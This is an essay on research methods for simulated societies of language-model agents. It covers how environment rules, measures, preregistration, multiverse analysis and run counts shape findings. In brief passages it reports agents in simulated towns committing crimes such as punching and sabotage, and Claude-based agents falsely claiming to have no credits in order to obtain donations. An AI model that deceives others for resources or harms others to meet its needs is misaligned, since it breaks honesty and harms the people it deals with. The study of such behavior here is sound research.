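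How much agents use a harmful tool also depends on what they lose by using it. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) changed one rule at a time in a smaller simulated world. Five agents, each running on a different small open model, earned energy by answering exam questions over 30 rounds. Every token they generated used up energy, and an agent that ran out stopped working until another agent donated some. Agents were prompted to maximize their own energy in one condition and the group's in the other. Each version had five runs.

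In one version, agents could spend 10 energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times in total, and only when agents were working for themselves. Sabotage took up the agent's single action for the round, so the saboteur gave up a chance to earn. In Emergence World, an agent can punch someone and then carry on with other things, and the prompt presents the punch as a way to meet a need. These differences could help explain why agents used the crime tools so much more there, but the two studies also used different models.

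The code could enforce the bans in two ways. It could block crimes, as it already blocks votes cast outside the town hall. Akkil and colleagues recommend this kind of safeguard for real systems because it works whatever the model decides. But their measure counts only completed crimes, so every town would score zero even though the models hadn't changed. To compare models, researchers would have to count attempted crimes instead. Alternatively, the code could allow crimes and punish them automatically, for instance with a fine. This would test whether agents respond to penalties, which the current design can't show because punishment depends on the other residents.

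Plentiful energy would probably change the table most. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they did not do what they needed to survive. If energy had not run out, they might have finished with ten survivors and almost no crime, matching the Claude town on both measures.

Scarcity also gives agents a reason to lie, because they need credits to survive. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception of any town. Agents would announce that they had no credits and were about to shut down, when the records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, though these came from only a few episodes because agents often sent the same plea to several others.

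Hansen and colleagues tested something close to plentiful energy. The energy cost of each model call was

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × *S*^α

where *T* is the number of tokens generated and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. With α = 0.5, a token cost twice as much for a model of size 4, and three times as much for one of size 9, as it would without the size penalty. The two largest models ran out of energy in every run. When agents were working for the group, the others donated to revive them, and one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations.

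Hansen and colleagues then set α to 0, which removed the penalty. No agent ran out of energy, and no agent donated anything in either condition. A researcher who had tried only the first rule could have described the agents as generous. The change removed the larger models' disadvantage, but it also reduced the energy every agent used per token, so it shows the effect of abundance more clearly than the effect of equality.

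A rule's name can also be misleading. In the version called "scarcity", Hansen and colleagues cut the number of questions per round from 12 to 6, and the three small agents still survived every round when working for themselves. But six questions were enough for each of the five agents to have one to itself, so three per round would have been a harder test.

### Networks and feeds

The environment's rules also determine what agents can see. Ye and colleagues varied this in their simulated social network of 100 agents, who saw posts only from their direct contacts. They ran each condition 30 times.

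The researchers first changed which agents were connected, keeping each agent's number of contacts the same by swapping the ends of two links at a time. For example, A–B and C–D became A–D and C–B. Repeating this produced three starting networks in which like-minded agents were connected slightly, moderately or somewhat more often than by chance.

Stance assortativity is the tendency to interact with agents who share one's opinion. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 0.142 in the first network to 0.247 in the second and 0.287 in the third. The share of interactions between agents in the same opinion group rose from 46% to 54% and then stayed level. Ye and colleagues conclude that a modest change in the network was enough to turn mostly cross-group contact into something like an echo chamber.

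That conclusion depends on treating 50% as the threshold. There are three opinion groups (for regulation, against it and neutral), so agents who ignored opinion would have fewer than half of their interactions within their own group. If both measures use the same groups, the published figures imply that about 37% of interactions in the first network would be within-group by chance, and the reported 46% is well above that. The starting network clearly affected how strong the clustering was, but whether it created an echo chamber depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

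Another experiment kept like-minded connections at a similar, moderate level but changed which agents had the most contacts. The same-group share was 69% when the best-connected agents opposed regulation and 76% when they supported it, both far above the 54% in the earlier network. The particular network may therefore matter more than the property the researchers meant to vary. Testing several networks of each kind would show how much the results depend on the particular network.

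The results for two other rules changed between the first paper and the October 2026 follow-up by Ye and colleagues. The table shows the effect on stance assortativity with GPT-5.2.

| Change | First paper | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed of 10 posts instead of 5 | Up 0.030 (p = .014) | Up 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.021) |
| Chance of acting in a round 0.5 instead of 0.3 | No significant change | Up 0.068 (0.041 to 0.095) |

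The first paper found that feed size mattered and activity did not, while the follow-up found the reverse. Both papers describe the same default settings. The first did not adjust its p-values for the number of tests, so its feed result may have been a false positive. The follow-up compared runs with matching seeds, which can make a real effect easier to detect and might explain its activity result. Changes in the code or the model could also explain the disagreement. Until this is resolved, neither paper alone is a reliable basis for deciding which of the two rules is harmless.

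The follow-up also shows that a change in wording can have as large an effect as a change in the simulated world. Rewriting GPT-5.2 agents' personas from bullet points to prose lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the 0.145 gap between the first and third networks. Across the two formats, the agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but directed it at the same agent in only 55%.

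### Which rules belong to the claim

Ye and colleagues' distinction between relevant and irrelevant changes applies to environment rules as well as wording. For a claim about echo chambers, they treat the starting network as relevant, and feed size and activity as irrelevant. A rule's relevance depends on the claim, so feed size would be central to a claim about how platforms should recommend posts.

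For Emergence World, the division might look like this.

| Claim | Rules that belong to it | Incidental rules to vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents on a given model refrain from crime when it is possible and unpunished | Crime tools, written bans, no automatic penalties | Speed of energy loss, Influence from punching, wording of the tool descriptions |
| Scarcity leads agents to steal or lie | Energy loss and the price of recharging | Arson tool, voting threshold, number of locations |
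| Agents can govern themselves | Proposals, votes and binding laws | The 70% threshold, when voting closes, the duty to vote |

Researchers can't vary everything in a world with more than 120 tools, but they can vary the two or three incidental rules most likely to produce the result. For crime in Emergence World, good candidates are the Influence reward for punching and the speed of energy loss. Testing two settings of each rule with two models takes eight towns, one for each combination. According to Akkil and colleagues, the towns' crime counts separated within the first week, so the test would not need the full 15 days.

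Readers can start with the list of actions and their descriptions. They can check whether the prompt rewards the behavior the study reports, whether agents had any practical alternative, and whether the code allowed a different outcome. They can then check whether the researchers ever changed the rule that seems most responsible for that behavior. If the researchers never did, the conclusion should name that rule, as in "Gemini agents often committed crimes in a town where punching restored Influence and no penalty was automatic".

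## Choosing what to measure and fixing it before the run

The log of a finished run contains only actions, messages and memories, so researchers who want to report on roles, norms or personalities need a rule for turning log entries into numbers. Akkil and colleagues applied such a rule when they left intimidation out of their crime totals. Researchers can usually defend several rules, which can produce different results for the same run.

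### How agents in Project Sid got their roles

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed groups of agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things. Altera reports that the agents divided themselves into roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith. It based this claim on an experiment in which 30 agents spent 20 minutes in one village. They all had the same personality, the same goal of surviving and building an efficient community, and the same memories of where to find farmland, animals, trees and ores.

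Every 5 to 10 seconds, the program prompted the language model for an agent's current "social goal". A typical goal was to focus on farming so that the village would have a stable food supply. After the simulation, GPT-4o inferred a role from each set of five goals from an agent. A role in this study is therefore a model's label for an agent's stated intentions.

By this measure, the agents took on different roles and mostly kept them. Altera also ran villages without the module that lets agents form profiles of one another. In those villages, most agents had similar roles, and the roles did not last. Altera ran each version three times.

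Altera uses the word "autonomously" for this result, but the prompts directed the agents more than that word suggests. The agents' shared personality traits included a preference for working alone. Each request for a goal listed what the other agents were doing and instructed the agent to keep its current goal unless it had none or had already achieved it. The request also included the instruction "Do NOT choose to be a builder." Altera's own criteria require specialization to arise without explicit direction or constraints, but an instruction to keep one's goal is a direction to persist.

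The comparison with the villages that lacked the module is still useful evidence, because Altera ran new simulations for it. If those agents were also told to keep their goals, the instruction alone was not enough to produce lasting roles. But three runs per version is a small sample, even if each run includes many agents.

The role labels also leave room for choice. Altera notes that some sets of goals fit more than one role. Its example engineer wants to build an automated farm, so it could also be labeled a farmer, and its example explorer could also be labeled a curator. The prompt had ruled out the builder role, but builders still appear in the analysis of actions, so either some agents ignored the instruction or GPT-4o gave the label to agents with other goals.

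This matters because Altera summarizes each village by the entropy of its roles, a measure of variety. If *p*ᵣ is the share of agents with role *r*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵣ log₂ *p*ᵣ

The entropy of the agents' roles is 0 if all agents have the same role, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more roles. If a judge labels 12 of 30 agents as farmers, 6 as engineers, 6 as explorers and 6 as curators, the entropy is 1.92 bits. If another judge counts the engineers as farmers and the curators as explorers, it falls to 0.97 bits, although no agent has behaved differently.

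The entropy of jobs in the whole village also can't distinguish a village of specialists from one where everybody takes turns. Subtracting the average entropy of jobs within each agent gives a measure that can. The table shows this difference, *D*, for three imaginary villages with four agents and up to four jobs.

| Village | Variety in the village | Variety within each agent | *D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
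| Each agent keeps a different job | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Every agent rotates through all four jobs | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Every agent always farms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Altera used a separate chart of each agent's role over time to show that roles persisted. It also compared the roles with the agents' actions. For example, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, while guards crafted fences. This comparison helps support the role labels, which came only from stated goals. However, Altera rescaled the action counts to make rare actions as visible as common ones, so an action that one guard performed once can look exclusive to guards.

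Altera's measure of religious conversion shows even more clearly how a definition can shape a result. In a single simulation of 500 agents, 20 were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. Any other agent counted as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Agents could move up a level but never down.

Altera reports that conversions rose steadily for two hours, but the total was cumulative and could not have fallen. Even an agent who told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as converted. A count of agents who had mentioned the religion approvingly in the past ten minutes could have fallen.

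### How identical agents got different personalities

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) studied whether identical agents become distinct individuals. Ten agents running on a small version of Llama 2 moved around an empty grid for 100 steps. They started with no personas or memories and differed only in name and position. At each step, an agent sent a message to any others within five squares, rewrote its memory and chose a move.

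Before and after the run, the agents answered the 93 questions of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality test whose four either/or scales combine into 16 types, each with a four-letter code. At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. At the end, there were four ISTJs, three ENTJs and one each of ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. Takata and colleagues conclude that personalities emerged through interaction, and suggest that the agents may have taken on roles as leaders and followers.

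Counting types exaggerates small differences. On a scale with 21 questions, an agent that gives 11 extraverted answers gets an E and one that gives 10 gets an I. Takata and colleagues write that the initial scores on three of the four scales were near 50%, and that a few different answers probably explain why one agent started with a different type. A few answers could also explain some of the differences in type at the end. The average distance between the agents' full sets of answers would measure how far apart they were.

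Most of the agents also changed in the same direction. Eight of the ten switched from F (feeling) to T (thinking), seven switched from N (intuition) to S (sensing), and all ten kept their J (judging). A researcher who measured the group's average change could have used the same answers to report a shared shift in personality.

It is also unclear how much of this came from interaction. Takata and colleagues ran the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, including a range of zero, where no agent received any messages. They found more types when agents could communicate, but they show this only in pie charts and report no statistical test. ENTJ was the most common final type at every range, including zero. If the agents at range zero also began mostly as INFJ, many of them changed type without receiving any messages. That would fit the finding by Zheng, Luo and Luu that their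 agents' questionnaire answers shifted nearly as much after writing alone as after conversation.

An agent's memory was part of its prompt when it took the test. The preprint by Takata and colleagues includes one agent's final memory, which reads like the minutes of a project meeting, with assigned tasks, regular check-ins and a system for making decisions. A model given this text may answer like an organized planner. To check this, researchers could give a fresh agent the same memory and see whether it gets the same personality type. They could also paraphrase the memory and repeat the test, because a lasting personality should not depend on the memory's wording.

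In the same study, Takata and colleagues mapped the agents' texts by meaning and found that the memories were spread out, but messages were similar among agents who were talking to each other. A paper could therefore report that identical agents diverge or that they become alike, depending on whether it measured memories or messages.

### Other measures of difference

Other studies of agent groups have used different measures. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that chatted with people and with one another. It measured separability, which is high if an agent's messages resemble each other more than they resemble other agents' messages. Separability increased over time, but the paper cautions that this reflects each agent's concerns and behavior rather than a stable personality. Two copies of a model would be easy to separate if one talked about gardens and the other about chess, even if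 they would behave identically when given the same topic.

*Interaction Theater* (2026) instead measures how much a single agent's comments vary, partly by compressing pairs of them. If two comments are nearly identical, a compressed file containing both is only slightly larger than a compressed file containing one. An agent can score high on this measure without differing from its neighbors.

Agents can also differ without dividing labor. Four agents that each stick to a different useless job would have the highest possible *D* in the table above. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) distinguishes stable differences among agents from their ability to complement one another, and argues that complementary roles improve a group's performance only if its members also share a goal.

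*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) studies teams of three agents. Its strictest measure counts cases in which at least two of the three messages match character for character. This gives only a lower bound on how often division fails, since two agents can do the same job in different words. A looser measure uses a model to judge whether the agents divided the work. The paper traces the division to one prohibition in the planning agent's prompt. Without the role instructions, every agent stated its own final answer.

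A measure based on coded behavior supports the idea that agents can differentiate without assigned roles. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports on 208 runs and 13,786 coded messages. Groups that mixed several models differentiated much more than groups of one model, and agents working in isolation showed almost none of the coded behaviors. This is stronger evidence than a single run, but it concerns behavior in conversation, so it does not show that copies of one model would get different scores on a personality test or choose different jobs in Minecraft.

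### The arithmetic of choosing afterward

A team that computes many measures and then chooses one will often find something even if nothing is there. Suppose it compares two kinds of village on 20 independent measures that have no true difference, and uses the customary 5% threshold for each. The chance that a given test correctly finds nothing is 0.95, so the chance of at least one false positive is

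1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

With five independent measures, each tested at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Measures taken from the same log are usually correlated, which makes the true figure lower, but it can still be far above 5%. If the team plans to report 20 measures, it can use a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each, which keeps the overall chance under 5%.

This correction works only if the team counts every test it might have relied on. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers define this family of tests in advance, because variations in prompts, settings and parsing rules quickly increase the number of comparisons.

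When a team decides what counts as individuality only after reading the log, no threshold can correct for the problem that Gelman and Loken call forking paths.

### What Vaccaro's template asks for

Preregistration limits this freedom. Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents has the following parts.

| Part | What the researchers write down |
| --- | --- |
| Models and settings | The exact version of each model, the temperature and other sampling settings, seeds, and limits on length, time and retries; the access date for a model on a company's servers |
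| Prompts | The full text, with any examples; the rules for retrieving and ranking any added material |
| Pilot history | How many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced the hypothesis |
| Main analyses | The primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it; a label for everything exploratory |
| Judge models | The judge's version and prompt, and what happens if judges disagree or refuse to answer |
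| Exclusions | What happens to malformed, refused or filtered responses |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and range of settings they will vary, with a promise to report all the results |
| Staged designs | Rules for changing a later stage in response to an earlier one |
| Sharing | Where they will put the outputs, data and code |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

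Traditional templates are most likely to lack the pilot history. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries 15 prompts and registers the last. This can be ordinary development work, but if the researcher kept that prompt because it gave the expected result, the registered experiment is a weaker test than it appears.

The rules for parsing and excluding answers can change a study's result. Suppose agents make 100 moves in a cooperation game, and the program reads 80 as cooperation and 10 as defection but can't read the other 10. The cooperation rate is 89% if the researcher drops the unreadable answers and 80% if they count as defections, which is how Ye and colleagues' program treats them after one retry. The gap matters most if one condition produces more unreadable answers than another.

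A preregistration needs to describe judge models in as much detail as the agents. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that studies using language models for labeling register a definition of the concept, a fixed set of labels, a scoring guide that covers borderline cases, and some items with known answers to detect drift in the judge. A scoring guide for roles, for example, would need a rule for whether an agent that wants an automated farm counts as an engineer or a farmer.

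Researchers should also compare the judge's coding with human coding. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, people checked the coding of 609 messages and found systematic errors, which the researchers then corrected. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, the researchers finalized the scoring guide before the first judgment, but the judge could still infer which condition a transcript came from. When the text reveals the condition, researchers should include at least one measure that does not depend on a judge.

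Staged designs let researchers learn from a pilot without improvising, because they set rules beforehand for how its results will change the design. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%. For a simulated town, the rule might be to double the agents' starting energy if more than half of them die on the first day.

A plan for a simulated society also needs to specify the environment rules, the memory settings and the unit of analysis, which should normally be the run.

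In psychology, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that preregistration works. The comparison is encouraging but not decisive, because researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways or study different questions.

### Anchoring in 2,430 versions

To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor (the arbitrary number) and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

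9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

Each specification gave an anchoring index, which is 0 when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move toward it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have selected three models from different families that all showed humanlike anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

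The demonstration is good evidence that one specification is not enough, but the full range of estimates probably overstates how much the effect depends on the specification. The highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates would be far apart even if the true effect were always the same. Every choice except the outlier rule also changed the experiment itself, so the estimates come from 1,215 experimental setups, each analyzed in two ways. Vaccaro presents the test as an illustration and does not claim to settle whether models show anchoring.

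In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) studied simulated survey respondents, which answer questions without interacting with each other. He compared the answers from 252 configurations with those of 85 people. The correlation between two attitude scales was 0.26 among the people but ranged from −0.26 to 0.71 across configurations. One configuration produced a correlation of 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed this to −0.18. Configurations that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another, so researchers could not simply find the best one and reuse it.

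Crainic, Yee and Koh obtained a more reassuring result in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. They tested hundreds of prompt specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. The simulated difference between Democrats and Republicans was in the right direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases. Its size was less accurate, at roughly twice the real difference on the better-posed questions.

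### What a multiverse can establish

All three papers use multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many defensible specifications and report every result. Vaccaro suggests preregistering the whole multiverse, including the rule for combining its results. A team that can't justify a single definition of "role" could then commit to several.

Researchers can do much of a multiverse analysis of a simulated society without running the simulation again. For example, they can relabel a stored log using every combination of three judges, three lists of roles and three window lengths, which gives 27 analyses. Changing the persona or the environment rules requires new runs, so the analysis of a large simulation can cover many measures but only a few designs.

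In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue that multiverse analysis works well for criticism, because it can show that a published analysis could have come out differently. They think it is less reliable for finding the right answer, because the result depends on which specifications the researchers include. In their example, one team ran a multiverse on technology use and adolescent well-being and concluded that any association was small. Another team ran its own on the same data and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

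Rohrer and colleagues' most important warning is about the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. Specifications with different estimands answer different questions, so differences between their results provide little information about uncertainty. Rohrer and colleagues cite a critic's reanalysis of a large multiverse in political science. Many of the original models were no longer justified once the critic had chosen a clear estimand, and those models had produced much of the variation.

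In studies of agent individuality, personality type, message similarity and job choice are different estimands. If Takata and colleagues' agents have diverse memories and similar messages, both results can be correct, and an average of the two would be meaningless. If two judges assign jobs from the same action log, their results belong in one multiverse analysis because both judges are trying to measure the same thing.

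Rohrer and colleagues also describe an "illusion of probability", in which readers mistake the share of specifications that show a division into roles for the probability that the division is real. If 80% of specifications show it, that doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that it is real, because the specifications are not equally plausible and they use the same data. The 27 analyses, for example, all use a log from the same three runs.

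### Can researchers register a surprise?

Vaccaro argues that preregistration permits exploration as long as researchers label it. This is a response to the concern that preregistration is poorly suited to emergent behavior, since researchers run these simulations partly because they can't list every pattern in advance. Project Sid and the study by Takata and colleagues were valuable as exploration because they showed that such patterns might occur and gave others something to test. A registration requirement that discouraged them would have done harm.

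A team can also rerun a simulation, which is not possible in most human studies. It can read the logs of five runs, notice that agents seem to divide into roles, write down a definition of that division, and test it on new runs with a registered plan. A team that can afford only one run cannot do this. Saving half the agents or the last few days for the test does not help much, because they share a history with the part the team has already read.

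More seriously, researchers can run an experiment, see the result and only then register it. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) shows how little time and money such an experiment can take. One of its experiments began 38 seconds after registration and cost 39 cents. The paper's registration files are unusually thorough and state what would refute each hypothesis, which responses to exclude and when to stop. It also discloses ten pilot calls and an analysis added later. The researchers kept the files themselves, but even an outside registry could not have ruled out an earlier run that cost so little.

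Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. The record should be most useful for honest researchers who would otherwise forget how many versions they tried. Publishing the code doesn't replace the record, because the code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show the abandoned ones.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter solution, in which researchers register the experiment and a rule for choosing a model that does not exist yet, then run the test once that model comes out. They can't have tried their prompts on that model, and the paper reports that results found by searching through specifications often do not carry over to another model. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies.

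Fixing the plan before the test model is released rules out hidden trials on that model, but it also changes the question. If identical agents divide into roles with this year's model but not with the next one, the original result may have been a product of selection, or the models may differ. The method therefore suits claims about language models in general better than claims about one version. A company that wants to know how copies of its current model will behave together would learn more from new runs of that model, even though they give less protection against hidden trials.

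### A sample registration

The following plan is for an imaginary study of whether identical agents divide into roles. It uses the measure *D* from the three villages above.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | Identical agents divide into jobs more if they can see what the others are doing |
| Conditions | Visible: each prompt lists the others' current activities. Hidden: a description of the landscape, equally long, replaces the list |
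| World | 12 agents with the same persona and starting point; one named model version at temperature 0.7; map, code and full prompts attached. No prompt mentions roles or tells agents to keep their goals |
| Primary outcome | *D*, from the last 50 readable actions of each agent. An attached table assigns every action to one of six jobs |
| Unit and number | One run is one observation; 20 runs per condition, with no early stopping or additions |
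| Exclusions | Retry an unreadable action once, then skip it and report how many were skipped in each condition. Replace a run only if the server crashes |
| Decision rule | Supported if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean *D* lies wholly above 0.3 bits; contradicted if it lies wholly below; otherwise inconclusive |
| Secondary outcome | A named judge model assigns roles from stated goals, using a fixed list and without seeing names or conditions. Two people label 200 of the same sets |
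| Robustness | Two paraphrases of the goal prompt, with ten runs per condition for each; all results reported |
| Pilot history | Four runs with two prompts on the same model. The team dropped one prompt because agents stood still. No pilot data enter the analysis |
| Exploratory | Personality tests, names of roles and anything else found in the logs |

The primary outcome uses actions, so it doesn't depend on which agents a judge labels as farmers. The secondary outcome is closer to Altera's measure and would show whether stated goals give the same result. The 0.3-bit threshold is a judgment about how large a difference would be interesting, and another team could defend a different one. Like the tolerance in Ye and colleagues' audit card, the threshold is useful only if the team sets it before seeing the results.

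The hidden condition is needed because agents can specialize without responding to each other. One may start fishing by chance, record this in its memory and keep fishing. *D* would then be high in both conditions and the hypothesis would fail, though the result would still show that identical copies diverge. If *D* were high only in the visible condition, the agents would have divided the work in response to what they saw each other doing. With the visible condition alone, researchers could not tell these two results apart and could describe either as the spontaneous emergence of roles.

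## Deciding how many runs are needed

The sample registration counts each run as one observation, although each run has 12 agents. With 20 runs per condition, a researcher who counted agents instead would have 240 observations per condition and probably much narrower error bars. Counting agents would be valid only if the agents in a run were independent, meaning that once the condition is known, one agent's result doesn't help predict another's.

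### Why a large world can be a sample of one

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents can lose this independence. The experiment follows Music Lab, a study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, or worlds. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, one world of 1,440 agents could not see other agents' choices. In 16 other worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw each song's recommendation count so far. Half of these 16 worlds also sorted the titles by popularity.

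When agents chose alone, a song's share of the recommendations was almost the same in two random halves of the population. When they saw the counts, the shares varied more from world to world for every model, usually far more. In the worlds with sorted titles, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose alone did.

A researcher who had data from only one of these worlds could therefore measure a song's popularity in it very precisely, but would know little about the song's popularity in another. The sample size for a claim about how such worlds turn out is the number of worlds. The agent can be the unit of analysis if agents never affect one another, as in the world without counts.

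### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have a formula for observations that come in groups. For one run with *m* agents,

effective *n* = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the within-run correlation, the share of an outcome's total variation that comes from differences between runs. It is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if all agents in a run have the same result. The denominator is called the design effect.

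Ten agents with a within-run correlation of *r* = 0.5 provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent agents. Adding agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand agents are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

Education researchers use the same formula when they assign whole classes to a teaching method. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most within-group correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. There is no usual range for generative agents. Researchers also can't estimate *r* from a single run, because the estimate compares the variation between runs with the variation within them.

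### The controlled-clone experiment

Zheng, Luo and Luu had eight identical agents discuss a budget to test whether copies of one model remain independent after they interact. The agents ran on Qwen3-122B. The budget was a community grant in the Greenfield scenario and a company's fund for adopting AI in the Riverton scenario. Four agents received one briefing and four another, and agents talked only with those who shared their briefing. The main comparison in each scenario was between eight runs with conversation and five runs with the same briefings but no conversation.

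Zheng and colleagues averaged the shift in the eight agents' personality answers in each run and used an exact permutation test to compare the run averages. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 run averages into a group of eight and a group of five. In Greenfield, all eight runs with conversation had a larger shift than any of the five without, so no other division gives as large a difference. The p-value is therefore 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. In Riverton, the p-value was 0.0039.

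Zheng and colleagues also published p-values from tests that treat every agent as an observation. The table compares the two methods.

| Comparison | Runs | p, counting agents | p, counting runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation and briefings, against briefings only (Greenfield) | 8 and 5 | Below 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
| Conversation and briefings, against neither (Riverton) | 8 and 3 | 0.002 | 0.0545 |
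| The same comparison with a simpler memory system (Greenfield) | 3 and 3 | 0.00000006 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only if agents count as observations. The third row shows a limit on very small designs. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and a two-sided test counts the extreme division in each direction, so p can't fall below 2/20 however large the effect. With four runs in each group, the smallest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

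The paper's estimates of *r* don't support the claim in its title that interaction "breaks replicate independence". In the runs with conversation, *r* was −0.08 in Greenfield and 0.03 in Riverton. Without conversation, it was 0.13 and 0.04. A negative estimate is usually treated as zero. The largest design effect, 1.9, reduces 40 agents to an effective 21, and it comes from a condition in which the agents never interacted. Conversation clearly changed the average shift, but there is no sign that it made agents in the same run shift by similar amounts, which is what dependence means in the formula.

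Still, this is not enough evidence to conclude that researchers can count agents instead of runs. Eight runs give only a rough estimate of *r*. The two halves of each group also had different briefings and never talked to each other, so a calculation over all eight agents could miss a stronger correlation among the four agents within each half, who did talk to one another.

Dependence may also be much stronger for opinions on the topic being discussed. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents running on one model discuss a contested question for ten rounds. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the agents' opinions ended up less varied after discussion than in a run where the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. In 53 of the discussions, every agent that still held a position was on the same side, so asking a second agent which side it favored would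 have added no information.

The agents that worked alone also lost an average of 44% of the variation in their opinions, so some of the agreement came from the model itself. To separate the two causes, researchers can repeat the group's discussion of one question. If the group settles on different sides in different runs, its shared history affects the outcome. If it always settles on the same side, the model probably favors that side, and further runs will mostly confirm this.

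Since *r* differs between outcomes and is unknown in advance, it is safer to use the run as the unit of analysis whenever agents interact. If the agents turn out to be independent, the run averages will vary little, and the estimate will usually still be fairly precise if there are more than a handful of runs.

### What a few runs can establish

Many claims about simulated societies concern whether something happens, such as a norm forming or a population dying out. Suppose it happens in a share *p* of *n* runs. The textbook 95% interval for the true rate is *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If it happens in every run, *p* is 1 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the outcome is certain even after only three runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are unreliable in small samples and recommends the Wilson interval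 or a Bayesian one.

When an outcome occurs in all *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. The table also gives the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is more conservative and which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide in practice.

| Outcome seen in | Lowest compatible rate, Wilson | Lowest compatible rate, Clopper-Pearson |
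| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 runs | 21% | 2.5% |
| 3 of 3 runs | 44% | 29% |
| 10 of 10 runs | 72% | 69% |
| 20 of 20 runs | 84% | 83% |

One run can prove that an outcome is possible, but it gives almost no information about how often the outcome occurs, which is why the two methods disagree so much in the first row. Even if three runs all produce the outcome, it could still occur less than half the time. Raising the lower Wilson limit to 90% takes 35 runs that all produce the outcome.

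Mixed results give less precise estimates. If a norm forms in 7 of 10 runs, the Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%. A team that found the norm in 10 of 10 runs with a memory module and 7 of 10 without it would have only weak evidence that the module matters (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21).

Numerical outcomes can be just as unstable. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had four agents run the companies in a supply chain, from retailer to supplier, and measured how much more their orders fluctuated than customer demand did. In some games, a fire stopped production at the supplier's plant. Each of three seeds fixed customer demand, but not the randomness in the model's answers. Amar then repeated the games with the same seeds, prompts and settings.

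With GPT-6 Luna, the supplier's ratio in one of the games with a fire was 8 the first time and 134 the second. In the second set of games, the factory's orders fluctuated about six times as much with a fire as without one (ratios of 99.4 and 17.1). In the first set, they fluctuated about the same amount (59.5 and 63.6). Some model calls failed in the first set of games without a fire, and the program treated these failures as orders of zero, which affected that comparison. But no calls failed in either set of games with a fire, and those results still differed widely.

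Some larger differences appeared in both sets of runs. At every company, Luna's orders fluctuated more than those of a simple program that orders exactly what its customer ordered. Three runs can be enough to detect a difference that is large compared with the variation between runs.

### Choosing a number from a pilot

Amar recommends setting the number of seeds from the variance observed in a pilot. A common approximation for comparing two conditions is

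runs per condition ≈ 16 × *s*² / δ²

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of finding a true difference of that size at the 5% level.

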